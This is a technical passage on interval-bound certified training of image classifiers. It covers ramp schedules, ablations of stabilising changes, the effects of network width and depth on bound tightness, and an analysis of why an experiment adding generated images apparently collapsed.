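For the first few years, researchers kept training stable with very long ramps. Zhang and colleagues' CROWN-IBP used 3,200 epochs on CIFAR-10, as IBP had, and Kaidi Xu's group used 2,000 for a faster version of CROWN-IBP. Shi and colleagues then cut the total to 160 by addressing the causes of the instability. The table compares published results at ℓ∞ 8/255. Accuracies are in per cent, and training times are Shi and colleagues' estimates.

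| Method | Warm-up + ramp (epochs) | Total epochs | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP (2018) | 160 + 1,600 | 3,200 | 49.49 | 31.56 | 45 |
| CROWN-IBP (2019) | 320 + 1,600 | 3,200 | 45.98 | 33.06 | 101 |
| Faster CROWN-IBP (2020) | 100 + 800 | 2,000 | 46.29 | 33.38 | 58 |
| Stabilised IBP (2021), best run | 1 + 80 | 160 | 48.94 | 34.97 | 2.6 |

The verified accuracy of 34.97% (reported as a verified error of 65.03%) comes from the best of five runs. The average was 34.42%, still a percentage point above the best older result in the table. Shi and colleagues estimate that their method cuts training time by a factor of 20 to 60. The factor is 22 compared with the faster version of CROWN-IBP and 38 compared with the original. The upper end of the range comes from a comparison with a concurrent method that combined CROWN-IBP with a different activation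 function.

The first of their three changes was a new initialisation, which draws each weight from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n. The average absolute weight is then 2/n, and n/2 × 2/n = 1, so the average interval width stays the same from layer to layer. In CNN7's first fully connected layer, this makes the weights about 45 times smaller than Xavier initialisation does. The small weights also shrink the ordinary signal, which can hold back early training, when the radius is small and the task is still close to ordinary classification.

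The second change was batch normalisation after every convolution and after the hidden fully connected layer. Earlier certified networks used it after some layers or none. Batch normalisation shifts each unit's values towards zero before ReLU, so fewer units stay off across their whole interval. In 160-epoch networks that already had the other two changes, adding it cut the share of units that were always off from 91% to 76% and raised the share that were always on from 7% to 21%.

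The third was a penalty with two terms. One term penalises any layer whose average interval is more than twice as wide as the input's. The other penalises a layer if its always-on units contribute more than twice as much as its dead units, or vice versa, to the mean and variance of the layer's interval midpoints. The penalty's weight shrinks to zero as the radius reaches its target, so training at the full radius uses only the certified loss.

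To separate the effects of the changes, Shi and colleagues trained CNN7 with different combinations of them, five times each, on a 70-epoch and a 160-epoch schedule. Both schedules start with one epoch of warm-up. The shorter one then has 20 epochs of ramp and 49 at full radius, and the longer one has 80 and 79. The table gives average certified accuracy in per cent at 8/255. The standard deviations range from 0.10 to 0.49 points.

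| Batch normalisation | Initialisation | Penalty | 70 epochs | 160 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Standard | None | 29.82 | 30.57 |
| Convolutions only | Standard | None | 28.88 | 30.79 |
| Every layer | Standard | None | 30.12 | 32.99 |
| Every layer | New | None | 30.40 | 32.37 |
| Every layer | New | Width term | 31.04 | 33.26 |
| Every layer | New | Balance term | 30.62 | 33.54 |
| Every layer | Standard | Both terms | 30.71 | 33.66 |
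| Every layer | New | Both terms | 31.19 | 34.42 |

At 160 epochs, adding batch normalisation to the fully connected layer gave the largest single gain, 2.2 points, and it is also the simplest change to make. The new initialisation lowered certified accuracy by 0.6 points without the penalty but raised it by 0.8 with both penalty terms. For anyone adopting only part of the recipe, batch normalisation is therefore the best first change, and the initialisation is worth adding only with the penalty.

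### Whether length mattered or only stability

In the same experiment, stabilising training and training for longer both helped, but the extra epochs helped mainly once training was stable. Going from 70 to 160 epochs raised certified accuracy by 0.75 points without any of the three stabilising changes, 2.9 points with full batch normalisation and 3.2 points with all three. The stabilised network also did better after 70 epochs (31.19%) than the unstabilised one after 160 (30.57%), so stabilising training is the better first step.

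The longer schedule had both a longer ramp and more epochs at full radius, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the two helped. On Tiny ImageNet, Shi and colleagues varied only the ramp, keeping the total at 80 epochs. Doubling the ramp from 10 to 20 epochs raised clean accuracy from 24.80% to 25.71%, while certified accuracy barely changed, from 17.55% to 17.64%. They give no spread for these figures, so even the gain in clean accuracy is uncertain.

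The schedules also shortened much less in weight updates than in epochs. Shi and colleagues trained for 160 epochs with batches of 128 images, which makes 391 steps per epoch and about 62,600 steps in total. Gowal and colleagues trained for 3,200 epochs, which took 100,000 steps. The number of images processed fell twentyfold, but weight updates fell by only 37%. A team that copies the 160-epoch schedule with a much larger batch will make far fewer updates and may find the ramp too abrupt.

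More updates don't guarantee a better network, though. Gowal and colleagues also trained for 350 epochs with batches of 50, or 350,000 updates, and certified 28.30% of test images at 8/255, against 32.04% for the 3,200-epoch run. Because the batch size changed along with the number of epochs, the drop of nearly four points is weak evidence about the effect of training length alone. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, they cut training from 2,200 epochs to 240, and certified accuracy stayed within one point of the original.

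CROWN-IBP probably needs a long schedule only when it is trained with loss fusion, which Xu's group used to reduce computation by bounding the loss directly instead of first bounding each class's score difference. Their 2,000-epoch run with loss fusion reached 33.38%, but Shi and colleagues averaged only 30.33% with the same method in 160 epochs, even with full batch normalisation. Without loss fusion, 160 epochs gave 33.07%, which matches the original 3,200-epoch result. Kaulen and colleagues also left loss fusion out on CIFAR-10 because the results were generally better without it.

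None of these experiments trained a stabilised network for thousands of epochs, so they don't show when longer training stops helping. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) found that longer schedules improved Exp-IBP, a method closely related to MTL-IBP, compared with adversarial training. But that result concerns resistance to attacks, which can improve without a rise in certified accuracy.

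### Which settings matter most

Kaulen and colleagues also used the searches that produced the previous section's Pareto fronts to find which parts of a schedule most influence accuracy. They analysed the trials with fANOVA (functional analysis of variance), which takes a model that predicts accuracy from the settings and calculates each setting's share of the variation in predicted accuracy. A setting with a high share is worth tuning early, although the share doesn't indicate whether to raise or lower it.

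For each method, one of the most influential settings balances the certified loss against the clean or adversarial loss. This setting is κ for IBP and CROWN-IBP, the weight α for MTL-IBP, and the subselection ratio λ (the relative size of the small box) for SABR. The table gives its value, followed by the ramp length in epochs, for the network with the highest certified accuracy on each front.

| Method and setting | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 (160 epochs) | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 (260 epochs) | Tiny ImageNet, ℓ∞ 1/255 (160 epochs) |
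|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, κ from start to end | 0.26 to 0.18; 75 | 0.71 to 0.46; 163 | 1.00 to 0.87; 80 |
| CROWN-IBP, κ from start to end | 0.85 to 0.63; 74 | 0.94 to 0.56; 123 | 0.96 to 0.76; 59 |
| SABR, λ | 0.029; 108 | 0.5; 147 | 0.002; 44 |
| MTL-IBP, α | 0.002; 83 | 0.49; 111 | 0.001; 87 |

The end values of κ in this table are the published end values multiplied by the start values. The published figures are most likely fractions of the start value, because the search tuned the end value as such a fraction. Several published rows also list an end value above the start value, although the search allowed κ only to fall or stay level.

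Shi and colleagues, and later Mao and colleagues, dropped κ, the weight on the clean loss, and trained on the certified loss alone. Kaulen and colleagues' results suggest that this was a mistake, especially for CROWN-IBP. Most of their best IBP and CROWN-IBP networks still had about half or more of the weight on the clean loss at the end of training. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the three listed IBP networks ended with κ at about 0.89, 0.51 and 0.18. The network with the lowest κ had 6.1 points less clean accuracy and 1.7 points more certified accuracy than the one with the highest. Other settings differed too, but raising the final κ is probably the first change to try for a team that wants higher clean accuracy from IBP.

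CROWN-IBP also needs a schedule for β, the weight on its tighter bound. At a radius of 2/255, the listed networks ended training with β between 0.87 and 1, so they relied mostly or wholly on the tighter bound throughout. At 8/255, they ended with β below 0.06, so by then they were training with nearly pure IBP. The usual advice to phase out the tighter bound therefore suits the larger radius but not the smaller one.

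Training at a larger radius than the test radius also had a strong influence. The IBP network with the highest certified accuracy at 8/255 was trained at 11.7/255, or 1.47 times the test radius. The middle network on that front, trained at exactly 8/255, had 5.9 points more clean accuracy and 2.5 points less certified accuracy. SABR used multiples of up to 1.78 on Tiny ImageNet. Kaulen and colleagues also report that a larger training radius raises IBP's certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, but the three networks they list don't follow this pattern. The one with the largest multiple, 1.40, has the lowest certified accuracy, perhaps because it also kept κ highest.

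Better results on CIFAR-10 often came with longer warm-up and ramp phases than other recent studies had used. Shi and colleagues and Mao and colleagues used at most one epoch of warm-up, whereas the listed MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 used four or five. Kaulen and colleagues link their better trade-offs to the longer warm-up. SABR's networks in the same test used ramps of 104 to 108 epochs out of 160, but on Tiny ImageNet, SABR did better with short ramps of 25 to 44 epochs. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so a ramp tuned on one dataset may not work as well on another.

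Since the total number of epochs was fixed, each epoch added to the warm-up or ramp left one fewer at full radius. SABR's best network at 2/255 had only 49 full-radius epochs. These results concern how to divide a fixed schedule, so they can't show whether a longer one would help. Training used batches of 512 images, or about 98 steps per epoch. Kaulen and colleagues chose this size to make full use of their GPUs, although larger batches had lowered performance in their preliminary tests.

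Some of the best values lie at or near the limits of the search. It allowed at most five warm-up epochs, and several networks used all five. It also kept α between 0.001 and 0.5, and MTL-IBP's best values were close to the lower limit at the small radii and to the upper limit at 8/255. Better settings may exist beyond these limits, so anyone reproducing the search should widen them.

The ramp's share of training has changed less than the total number of epochs. It took half of the run in both Gowal and colleagues' schedule and Shi and colleagues' 160-epoch schedule. It took between 37% and 63% for ten of the twelve networks in the table above, and the other two are SABR networks. A reasonable first schedule for CIFAR-10 is therefore 160 epochs at 2/255 or 260 at 8/255, with one to five epochs of warm-up and a ramp of about half the total. The loss weights and the training radius are worth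 tuning first, ideally together, because Kaulen and colleagues found that the settings interact strongly.

### Signs that a schedule has failed

When a network collapses to a constant prediction, its clean and certified accuracy are both at chance level. On CIFAR-10 this is 10%, because the prediction is right for a tenth of the images and no perturbation changes it. The loss stays near ln 10 (2.30) on CIFAR-10, or ln 200 (5.30) on Tiny ImageNet. If the collapse comes early in the ramp, the radius is probably growing too fast for the network to adapt. The remedies are a longer or smoothed ramp, batch normalisation in every layer, and the new initialisation with its penalty. The share of dead units gives an earlier warning than accuracy does.

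High clean accuracy with almost no certified accuracy usually means that the certified loss has too little influence. MTL-IBP and SABR turn into adversarial training when α or λ is close to zero, and κ close to 1 has a similar effect in IBP. Kaulen and colleagues kept their search away from such networks by requiring, for example, at least 40% certified accuracy and 60% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The same pattern can also appear when nothing is wrong with the schedule. During the ramp, certified accuracy at the full target radius can be very low because the network hasn't trained at that radius yet. After training, a fast verifier can greatly underestimate the certified accuracy of an MTL-IBP or SABR network at a small radius, so complete verification on a few hundred images is worth running before changing the schedule.

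Learning-rate decay before the ramp ends is easiest to catch by checking the settings. It forces the network to adapt to a growing radius with much smaller steps, and a likely symptom is a certified loss that keeps climbing from the decay until the end of the ramp. On CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues first decayed the learning rate 5,000 steps after the ramp, and Shi and colleagues did so 39 epochs after it. Kaulen and colleagues allowed no earlier decay in their search, so the rule of waiting until the ramp ends rests on common practice, not on measured harm from decaying sooner. Lengthening a ramp can easily introduce this error because many training scripts set the decay at a fixed epoch. For example, Shi and colleagues' 160-epoch schedule has its first decay at epoch 120, but the ramp of the best IBP network at 8/255 ran until epoch 167. Defining the decay as a number of epochs after the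 ramp, as Kaulen and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

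## Choosing width and depth for interval-bound training

Once a schedule trains reliably, a team can ask whether a larger network would do better. Width (the number of units or convolutional filters per layer) and depth (the number of layers) affect interval-bound training very differently because they loosen the IBP bounds at different rates.

### Where IBP loses precision

Suppose an input x can vary by ε in either direction. Two hidden units each copy x, and the output weights them by 1 and −0.5. The output is x − 0.5x = 0.5x, so its exact half-width is 0.5ε. IBP gives each hidden unit a half-width of ε, multiplies these by the absolute values of the output weights, and adds the results to get ε + 0.5ε = 1.5ε. It treats the two units as if they could move in opposite directions, although both are copies of x.

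Tightness is the width of the exact output range divided by the width of the IBP range, so here it is 0.5/1.5, or 1/3. If the last weight were +0.5, both half-widths would be 1.5ε and the tightness would be 1.

The same calculation works for any network made only of linear layers. With two weight matrices W₁ and W₂, the exact half-widths are |W₂W₁|ε and the IBP half-widths are |W₂||W₁|ε. The exact calculation multiplies the matrices first, so terms of opposite sign can cancel before absolute values are taken.

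ReLU makes the exact range hard to compute, so Mao and colleagues measure tightness for a very small box around an input, where no unit switches on or off and the network is effectively linear. On a three-layer MNIST network, this approximation was within 0.5% of the exact value up to the training radius of 0.05, and within 2.2% at 0.1.

### The sign condition

In a two-layer linear network, each entry of W₂W₁ connects one input to one output and is a sum with one term per hidden unit. Mao and colleagues prove that the network has tightness 1 exactly when no two terms in the same entry have opposite signs. Networks with no negative weights meet this condition, as do some with negative weights.

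The condition severely restricts what a network can compute. In a network with two inputs, two outputs and no zero weights, each hidden unit contributes one term to each of the four input–output pairs. Each of the unit's four weights appears in exactly two of those terms, so the product of the four terms is a square and therefore positive. The number of negative terms must then be even, so any three signs determine the fourth. At tightness 1, the terms that sum to each entry of W₂W₁ must all have the same sign, so the signs of any three entries also determine the sign of the fourth.

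In a d × d matrix, choosing the signs of one row and one column therefore fixes all the other signs. Only 2d − 1 of the d² signs are free, which is 19 out of 100 when d is 10. A network of this kind can't output both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ with tightness 1, because that would need three positive signs and one negative.

Setting some weights to exactly zero avoids this problem. If one hidden unit copies x₁ and another copies x₂, each input reaches each output through only one unit, so nothing can cancel and IBP is exact for both outputs. This solution needs a hidden unit for each input, which is one reason width matters.

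Architecture can also remove some of IBP's loss of precision. In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) prove that IBP loses no further precision in carrying a recurrent network's memory from one time step to the next if the network updates each part of that memory by multiplying it by a separate nonnegative number, as Mamba does.

### Tightness before and after training

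Before training, the weights have random signs, so cancellation is widespread. For a two-layer linear network with n hidden units and normally distributed weights, Mao and colleagues derive a tightness of about √(π/(2n)), which is 0.056 for 500 hidden units. Doubling the width to 1,000 lowers tightness to 0.040, but doubling the depth to four layers of the original width lowers it to 0.003 or less. Tightness falls with the square root of width but exponentially with depth. Two-layer ReLU networks start about 1.4 times tighter than linear ones, and tests on untrained CNN7 variants showed the same trends with width and depth.

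An initialisation with smaller weights, such as Shi and colleagues', narrows the intervals but can't improve tightness, because it shrinks the exact and IBP ranges equally. With that initialisation, the IBP loss hardly changed with depth, but tightness still fell exponentially. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, however, deeper networks had a much higher IBP loss at initialisation on CIFAR-10. CNN7's loss was almost 100 times that of a five-layer network, and an 18-layer residual network's was several orders of magnitude higher than CNN7's.

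IBP training then raises tightness. For linear networks, Mao and colleagues prove that a small training step that reduces the extra loss caused by the perturbation doesn't lower tightness. The proof assumes that changing the weights affects the exact range much less than the IBP range. They also measured tightness in a four-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. In the table, COLT uses no IBP bounds, and IBP-R uses them only as a weak penalty. The table lists clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers.

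| Method | Tightness, ℓ∞ 2/255 | Accuracies | Tightness, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.001 | 81.2 / – | 0.007 | 69.3 / – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4 / 60.7 | 0.057 | 51.7 / 26.7 |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2 / 62.0 | 0.124 | 51.4 / 27.9 |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6 / 57.7 | 0.950 | 48.2 / 31.2 |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0 / 51.3 | 0.977 | 42.2 / 31.0 |

Clean accuracy falls as tightness rises, as the sign condition would suggest. Certified accuracy has no such simple relation to tightness. The best result at 2/255 came with a tightness of 0.033, and the best at 8/255 with 0.950. A wider network can therefore be better even if its bounds are somewhat looser.

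### Why width helps after training

Wider layers have looser bounds at initialisation because their weights have random signs, and interval bounds ignore the cancellation between positive and negative terms. Training can change these signs, and a wide layer allows more ways to do so without losing information about the input.

A hidden layer wide enough to reconstruct data points exactly may be far too narrow to keep boxes from growing. Mao and colleagues show this with a linear network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Suppose the data vary in only 100 independent directions within a space of several thousand dimensions. A hidden layer of 100 units can reconstruct every data point exactly. But if those directions are random, IBP makes a box around a point about 64 times as wide, and even the exact output range is about 8 times as wide as the input's. With as many hidden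 units as input dimensions, each unit can copy one input value, and the box doesn't grow.

In a small experiment, Mao and colleagues used IBP to train fully connected networks with six hidden layers on MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. Widening each layer from 100 to 400 units raised clean accuracy from 85.70% to 90.31% and certified accuracy from 67.71% to 79.89%. Tightness fell only from 0.871 to 0.803, whereas the formula for untrained two-layer networks predicts that it would halve. Training had removed most of the wider network's initial disadvantage, and the added capacity more than offset the rest.

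### Measured effects of width and depth

The main evidence on depth comes from IBP networks with 3 to 13 layers, which Mao and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Certified accuracy, measured with IBP on the training images, peaked at seven layers and then dropped. More layers would normally help a network fit its training images, so the drop suggests that keeping the bounds usable restricted the deeper networks too much. Tightness fell steeply up to seven layers and then rose, which fits this explanation. The experiment did not measure performance on new images, and it covered only plain IBP.

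The same team varied CNN7's width from half to 16 times the standard. Certified accuracy on the training images rose with each increase in width, but by smaller and smaller amounts, and tightness declined gradually.

They then tested wider networks on new images, using complete verification with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent.

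| Test (ℓ∞) | Method | Standard CNN7 | Wider CNN7 | Change in certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | IBP | 98.83 / 98.10 | 98.86 / 98.23 (4×) | +0.13 |
| | SABR | 98.99 / 98.20 | 98.99 / 98.32 (4×) | +0.12 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 97.44 / 93.26 | 97.66 / 93.35 (4×) | +0.09 |
| | SABR | 98.82 / 93.38 | 98.48 / 93.85 (4×) | +0.47 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.93 / 55.85 | 68.06 / 56.18 (2×) | +0.33 |
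| | IBP-R | 78.43 / 60.87 | 80.46 / 62.03 (2×) | +1.16 |
| | SABR | 79.24 / 62.84 | 79.89 / 63.28 (2×) | +0.44 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 47.35 / 34.17 | 47.83 / 33.98 (2×) | −0.19 |
| | SABR | 50.78 / 34.12 | 51.56 / 34.95 (2×) | +0.83 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 25.33 / 19.46 | 25.40 / 19.92 (2×) | +0.46 |
| | SABR | 28.63 / 21.21 | 28.97 / 21.36 (2×) | +0.15 |

Mao and colleagues write that width improved certified accuracy in every setting, but their own figures show a small drop for IBP at 8/255. They report no spread between seeds, and most of the gains are individually small enough to be chance. The results are more convincing together, because certified accuracy rose in ten of the eleven comparisons. That would happen only about 0.6% of the time if width had no effect and rises and falls were equally likely. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, doubling the width added about half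 a point on average.

Returns from added width also diminished on Tiny ImageNet, where the team trained a half-width network too. Going from half to standard width added 0.70 points for IBP and 0.67 for SABR. Doubling the width again added 0.46 for IBP and 0.15 for SABR.

These results don't carry over to adversarial training. Mao and colleagues contrast them with work by Boxi Wu's group, which found that wider adversarially trained networks had higher clean accuracy but were less stable under perturbation.

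### Whether the gain survives tuning

Good tuning can matter more than width. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, doubling the width raised SABR from 62.84% to 63.28%, but Kaulen and colleagues reached 64.49% with the standard network by tuning all its settings. On Tiny ImageNet, widening the network gained SABR 0.15 points, while their tuned standard network reached 28.86%, more than seven points above either network in the table. Tuning on the test images is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

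Kaulen and colleagues also ran their full search on five architectures for CIFAR-10 at 2/255: CNN5, CNN7, CNN9, and CNN7 with half and double the filters. For each training method, they combined the five architectures' networks into one Pareto front. The results are in a plot without exact figures, but the text describes which architectures reached the fronts:

- **IBP:** one standard CNN7 appears on the front, with about the same trade-off as the wide networks around it.
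- **CROWN-IBP:** the front includes one CNN5, and wide networks again do very well.
- **MTL-IBP:** three standard CNN7s and one CNN5 share the front with wide networks.
- **SABR:** standard CNN7s make up more than half of the front, especially where certified accuracy is highest.

Width therefore still helps after full tuning, most clearly for IBP. For SABR, the benefit seems to disappear at high certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues mention no half-width or nine-layer network on any combined front, so the advice to stop at seven layers also holds on test images.

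They call the experiment preliminary, partly because they verified the extra architectures with a limit of only 300 seconds per image, which may favour smaller networks. Their compute figures list the standard CNN7 with a limit of 1,000 seconds, so if the combined fronts used those results, the wide networks were at a further disadvantage. Wider networks might make up more of SABR's front if every network had the same, longer limit.

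### What width does to optimisation

A wider network is usually easier to fit to its training data. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022) prove a version of this for IBP in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*. Their proof covers a two-layer ReLU network that separates two classes, where gradient descent with infinitely small steps trains only the first layer. If the radius is small enough and the network is wide enough, training reaches zero certified error with high probability, so IBP certifies every training image.

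Their proof comes down to a condition of the form

(a − bε)√m > c,

where m is the number of hidden units and a, b and c are positive quantities that don't depend on m. The term a√m reflects how long training can run before the weights have moved too far from their starting values for the proof to apply. This time grows with width because each unit in a wider network has to move less. The term bε√m comes from the initial IBP loss, which also grows with width because a wider network starts with wider intervals. Extra units help only while the first effect is stronger than the second.

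At a radius of zero, the condition requires √m to exceed c/a. If a, b and c stayed constant as the radius grew, a radius of a/(2b) would require √m to exceed 2c/a, so the network would need four times as many units. At a radius of a/b or more, no width would satisfy the condition. The proof would then give no guarantee, though training might still succeed.

Wang and colleagues' experiment on two MNIST digits, 2 and 5, fits the theory. They trained two-layer networks for 70 epochs at fixed ℓ∞ radii. At a radius of 0.04, the certified training error was still far from zero with 80,000 hidden units, the most that fit in their GPU's memory. At larger radii, networks with 2,000 and 5,000 units did no better than random guessing.

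These failures make the problem look worse than it is in practical training, because the radius was at its full value from the first step. A ramp might well have prevented some of them. But the experiment suggests that extra width can't make up for a bad schedule, so it makes sense to change the ramp after a collapsed run before trying a larger network.

### The cost of doubling width

The wide CNN7 has twice as many filters as the standard one in every convolution, but the same number of units in its hidden fully connected layer. On CIFAR-10, doubling the filters raises the number of parameters from 17 million to 35 million, still far fewer than in the billion-parameter networks of the Lipschitz family. It also doubles the number of unit values that training stores for each image, from about 230,000 to 460,000, so memory use should roughly double for a given batch size. There is no direct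 measurement of training memory, but Kaulen and colleagues had to halve the verifier's batch size from 1,024 to 512 to fit the wide network on the same hardware.

One forward pass takes about 3.7 times as much arithmetic, because most convolutions have twice as many inputs and twice as many outputs. Measured time rose much less, probably because the standard network leaves part of a modern GPU idle. The table gives the hours that Kaulen and colleagues spent on each search for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, including training and fast verification of each trial.

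| Method | CNN5 | Half-width CNN7 | Standard CNN7 | Double-width CNN7 | CNN9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 63 | 75 | 96 | 164 | 141 |
| CROWN-IBP | 135 | 211 | 318 | 624 | 435 |
| SABR | 111 | 173 | 227 | 400 | 336 |
| MTL-IBP | 114 | 182 | 237 | 409 | 340 |

Doubling the width multiplied training time by 1.7 to 1.8 for IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP, and by almost 2 for CROWN-IBP. These times come from H100 GPUs, and an older card with less spare capacity may slow down by a factor closer to the full 3.7.

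The effect of width on verification time is less clear, because the published times for the standard and wide networks were measured under different time limits. The half-width and double-width networks, which differ fourfold in width, had the same 300-second limit. From the narrower to the wider network, the average time per image rose from 2.5 to 4.7 seconds for IBP, from 5.3 to 8.8 for CROWN-IBP and from 14.0 to 21.4 for SABR, but fell from 16.6 to 14.0 for MTL-IBP. The averages cover different sets of tuned networks, so the fall doesn't show that width makes verification easier. The time limit also hides some of the time needed, because it cuts the slowest images short.

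### When to widen, and when to stop

1. **Tune the standard CNN7 first.** The loss weights, training radius and ramp have produced larger gains than width, and tuning them needs no extra memory.
2. **Train a half-width CNN7 with the same settings.** Its searches took 21% to 34% less time than the standard network's. If going from half to standard width adds little certified accuracy, doubling will probably add even less, because returns have diminished with width.
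3. **Double the filters in every convolution and keep seven layers.** Retune the loss weights at least, and compare Pareto fronts. If memory forces a smaller batch, use that batch size for the standard network too.
4. **Train each width with several seeds.** *Can pruning improve certified robustness of neural networks?* (2022), which studies the opposite change of removing weights, averages five seeds because certified training gave unstable results. With only three seeds per network, the typical gain of half a point may be too small to detect.
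5. **Double again only after a clear gain.** On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, the published test results stop at twice the standard width. Beyond that, only the certified accuracy on training images supports widening further.

Certified accuracy on the training images helps explain the result. It should be measured with the same verifier as certified test accuracy, on a few hundred images if complete verification is slow. No study has tested the rules below, but they follow from treating certified training accuracy as a measure of fit.

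| Effect of doubling on training images | Effect on test images | Likely limit |
|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy rises | Certified accuracy rises | Width, so another doubling may help |
| Certified accuracy rises | No change | The amount of training data |
| No change | No change | The loss weights, the radius or the schedule |
| More undecided images | More undecided images | The verifier's time limit |

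CNN5 is also worth trying when computing time is limited. Its searches took 34% to 58% less time than CNN7's, and it contributed one network to each of the combined CROWN-IBP and MTL-IBP fronts.

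## Adding training images to interval-bound training

If a wider network certifies more of its training images but no more of the test images, the next thing to try is more training images. These are easy to get, since a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images can generate millions more. Generated images have improved both adversarially trained networks and Lipschitz networks. But when Altstidl and colleagues used them to train networks with MTL-IBP, certified accuracy fell, eventually to zero. They concluded that MTL-IBP "cannot benefit from additional generated data".

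That conclusion is stronger than their results support. The collapse probably happened because the training radius never reached its target. The runs that probably did reach it show no gain either, but they used at most 200,000 generated images.

### The MTL-IBP experiment

Altstidl and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, adding between 50,000 and 10 million generated images. They trained for either 260 epochs, as De Palma and colleagues had for this test, or 520. They also tried setting α, the weight on the certified loss, to 0.5 and to 0.05. De Palma and colleagues had used 0.5 for this test and 0.05 for ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels.

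In the paper's main experiments, each epoch has 50,000 images, 35,000 of them generated, regardless of how many generated images are available. The MTL-IBP runs appear to follow the same rule. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent (the paper's caption reverses the two). An asterisk marks figures from only part of the test set.

| Generated images | α = 0.5, 260 epochs | α = 0.5, 520 epochs | α = 0.05, 260 epochs | α = 0.05, 520 epochs |
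|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.69 / 35.08 | 54.68 / 35.95 | 64.58 / 28.71* | 65.94 / 27.76* |
| 50,000 | 55.46 / 34.14 | 55.64 / 34.74 | 66.12 / 26.67* | 66.08 / 27.26* |
| 100,000 | 57.70 / 32.04 | 55.88 / 34.57 | 67.67 / 23.75* | 66.73 / 26.68* |
| 200,000 | 66.04 / 21.07* | 57.34 / 33.05 | 76.35 / 8.12* | 67.77 / 26.72* |
| 500,000 | 79.31 / 0.34* | 68.63 / 17.57* | 84.92 / 0.00* | – |
| 1 million | software error | 79.10 / 0.54* | software error | – |
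| 5 million | 94.60 / 0.00 | 94.60 / 0.00* | 94.67 / 0.00 | – |
| 10 million | 94.82 / 0.00 | 95.09 / 0.00 | 94.84 / 0.00 | – |

Without extra images, the 260-epoch run at α = 0.5 came close to the 53.35% and 35.44% that De Palma and colleagues published, so the basic set-up worked.

The asterisks mark results from an experiment that Altstidl and colleagues ran during peer review, stopping each verification after 24 hours. Some of the runs would have needed about two weeks. In 24 hours, such a run covers roughly 700 of the 10,000 test images, which gives a sampling error of about 1.7 points at a certified accuracy of 27%. The α = 0.05 columns therefore can't reliably show changes of a point or two, but the collapse is far too large to be sampling error.

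### Signs of an unfinished ramp

A clean accuracy of 95% is strangely high for this method. At α = 0.5, half of the loss is the IBP loss and half is the adversarial loss, and at a radius of 8/255 either one normally keeps clean accuracy well below 95%. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained CNN7 networks adversarially at this radius without any IBP loss. The networks had clean accuracies between 74% and 79% and withstood a strong attack on 36% to 43% of the test images.

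The collapsed MTL-IBP networks did not withstand attacks. Altstidl and colleagues note that verification of the networks with zero certified accuracy often finished quickly because an attack requiring little compute had already found counterexamples. Extra images are an unlikely cause of the collapse, since they make adversarially trained networks more robust. A training radius near zero would cause it, because both halves of the loss would then approach the clean loss.

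De Palma and colleagues' schedule has one epoch of warm-up and 80 of ramp, so the radius should reach its target after 81 epochs. Suppose the code converted those 81 epochs into steps using the size of the stored dataset. Each of them would then last for a full pass over the enlarged set, while training itself still stopped after 260 or 520 epochs of 50,000 images. With G generated images and E epochs, training would cover

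passes = 50,000 × E / (50,000 + G),

and the completed fraction of the ramp would be (passes − 1)/80, up to a maximum of 1. For 200,000 generated images and 260 epochs, that is 13 million images divided by 250,000, or 52 passes. The ramp would be 51/80 complete, and a linear ramp would stop at a radius of 5.1/255. A smoothed ramp would stop lower still. The table gives the same calculation for every run.

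| Generated images | 260 epochs: passes | Ramp | 520 epochs: passes | Ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 260 | Ends at epoch 81 | 520 | Ends at epoch 81 |
| 50,000 | 130 | Ends at epoch 162 | 260 | Ends at epoch 162 |
| 100,000 | 87 | Ends at epoch 243 | 173 | Ends at epoch 243 |
| 200,000 | 52 | Stops at 5.1/255 | 104 | Ends at epoch 405 |
| 500,000 | 24 | Stops at 2.3/255 | 47 | Stops at 4.6/255 |
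| 1 million | 12 | Stops at 1.1/255 | 25 | Stops at 2.4/255 |
| 5 million | 2.6 | Stops at 0.2/255 | 5.1 | Stops at 0.4/255 |
| 10 million | 1.3 | Stops at 0.03/255 | 2.6 | Stops at 0.2/255 |

With 10 million generated images, the warm-up alone would take 201 of the 260 epochs. The network would have trained almost entirely in the ordinary way, which is consistent with its 95% clean accuracy.

The number of passes also predicts certified accuracy well. At α = 0.5, a run of 260 epochs with 200,000 generated images (52 passes) reached 21.07%, and a run of 520 epochs with 500,000 (47 passes) reached 17.57%. The two runs with about 24 passes reached 0.54% and 0.34%, although one had twice as many generated images and epochs as the other. Among all 15 completed runs at this α, no run had higher certified accuracy than a run with more passes.

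Certified accuracy also falls steeply where the calculation suggests it should, around the 81 passes that the ramp takes to finish. It drops by only 3.9 points between 520 passes and 87, then by 11 points between 87 and 52.

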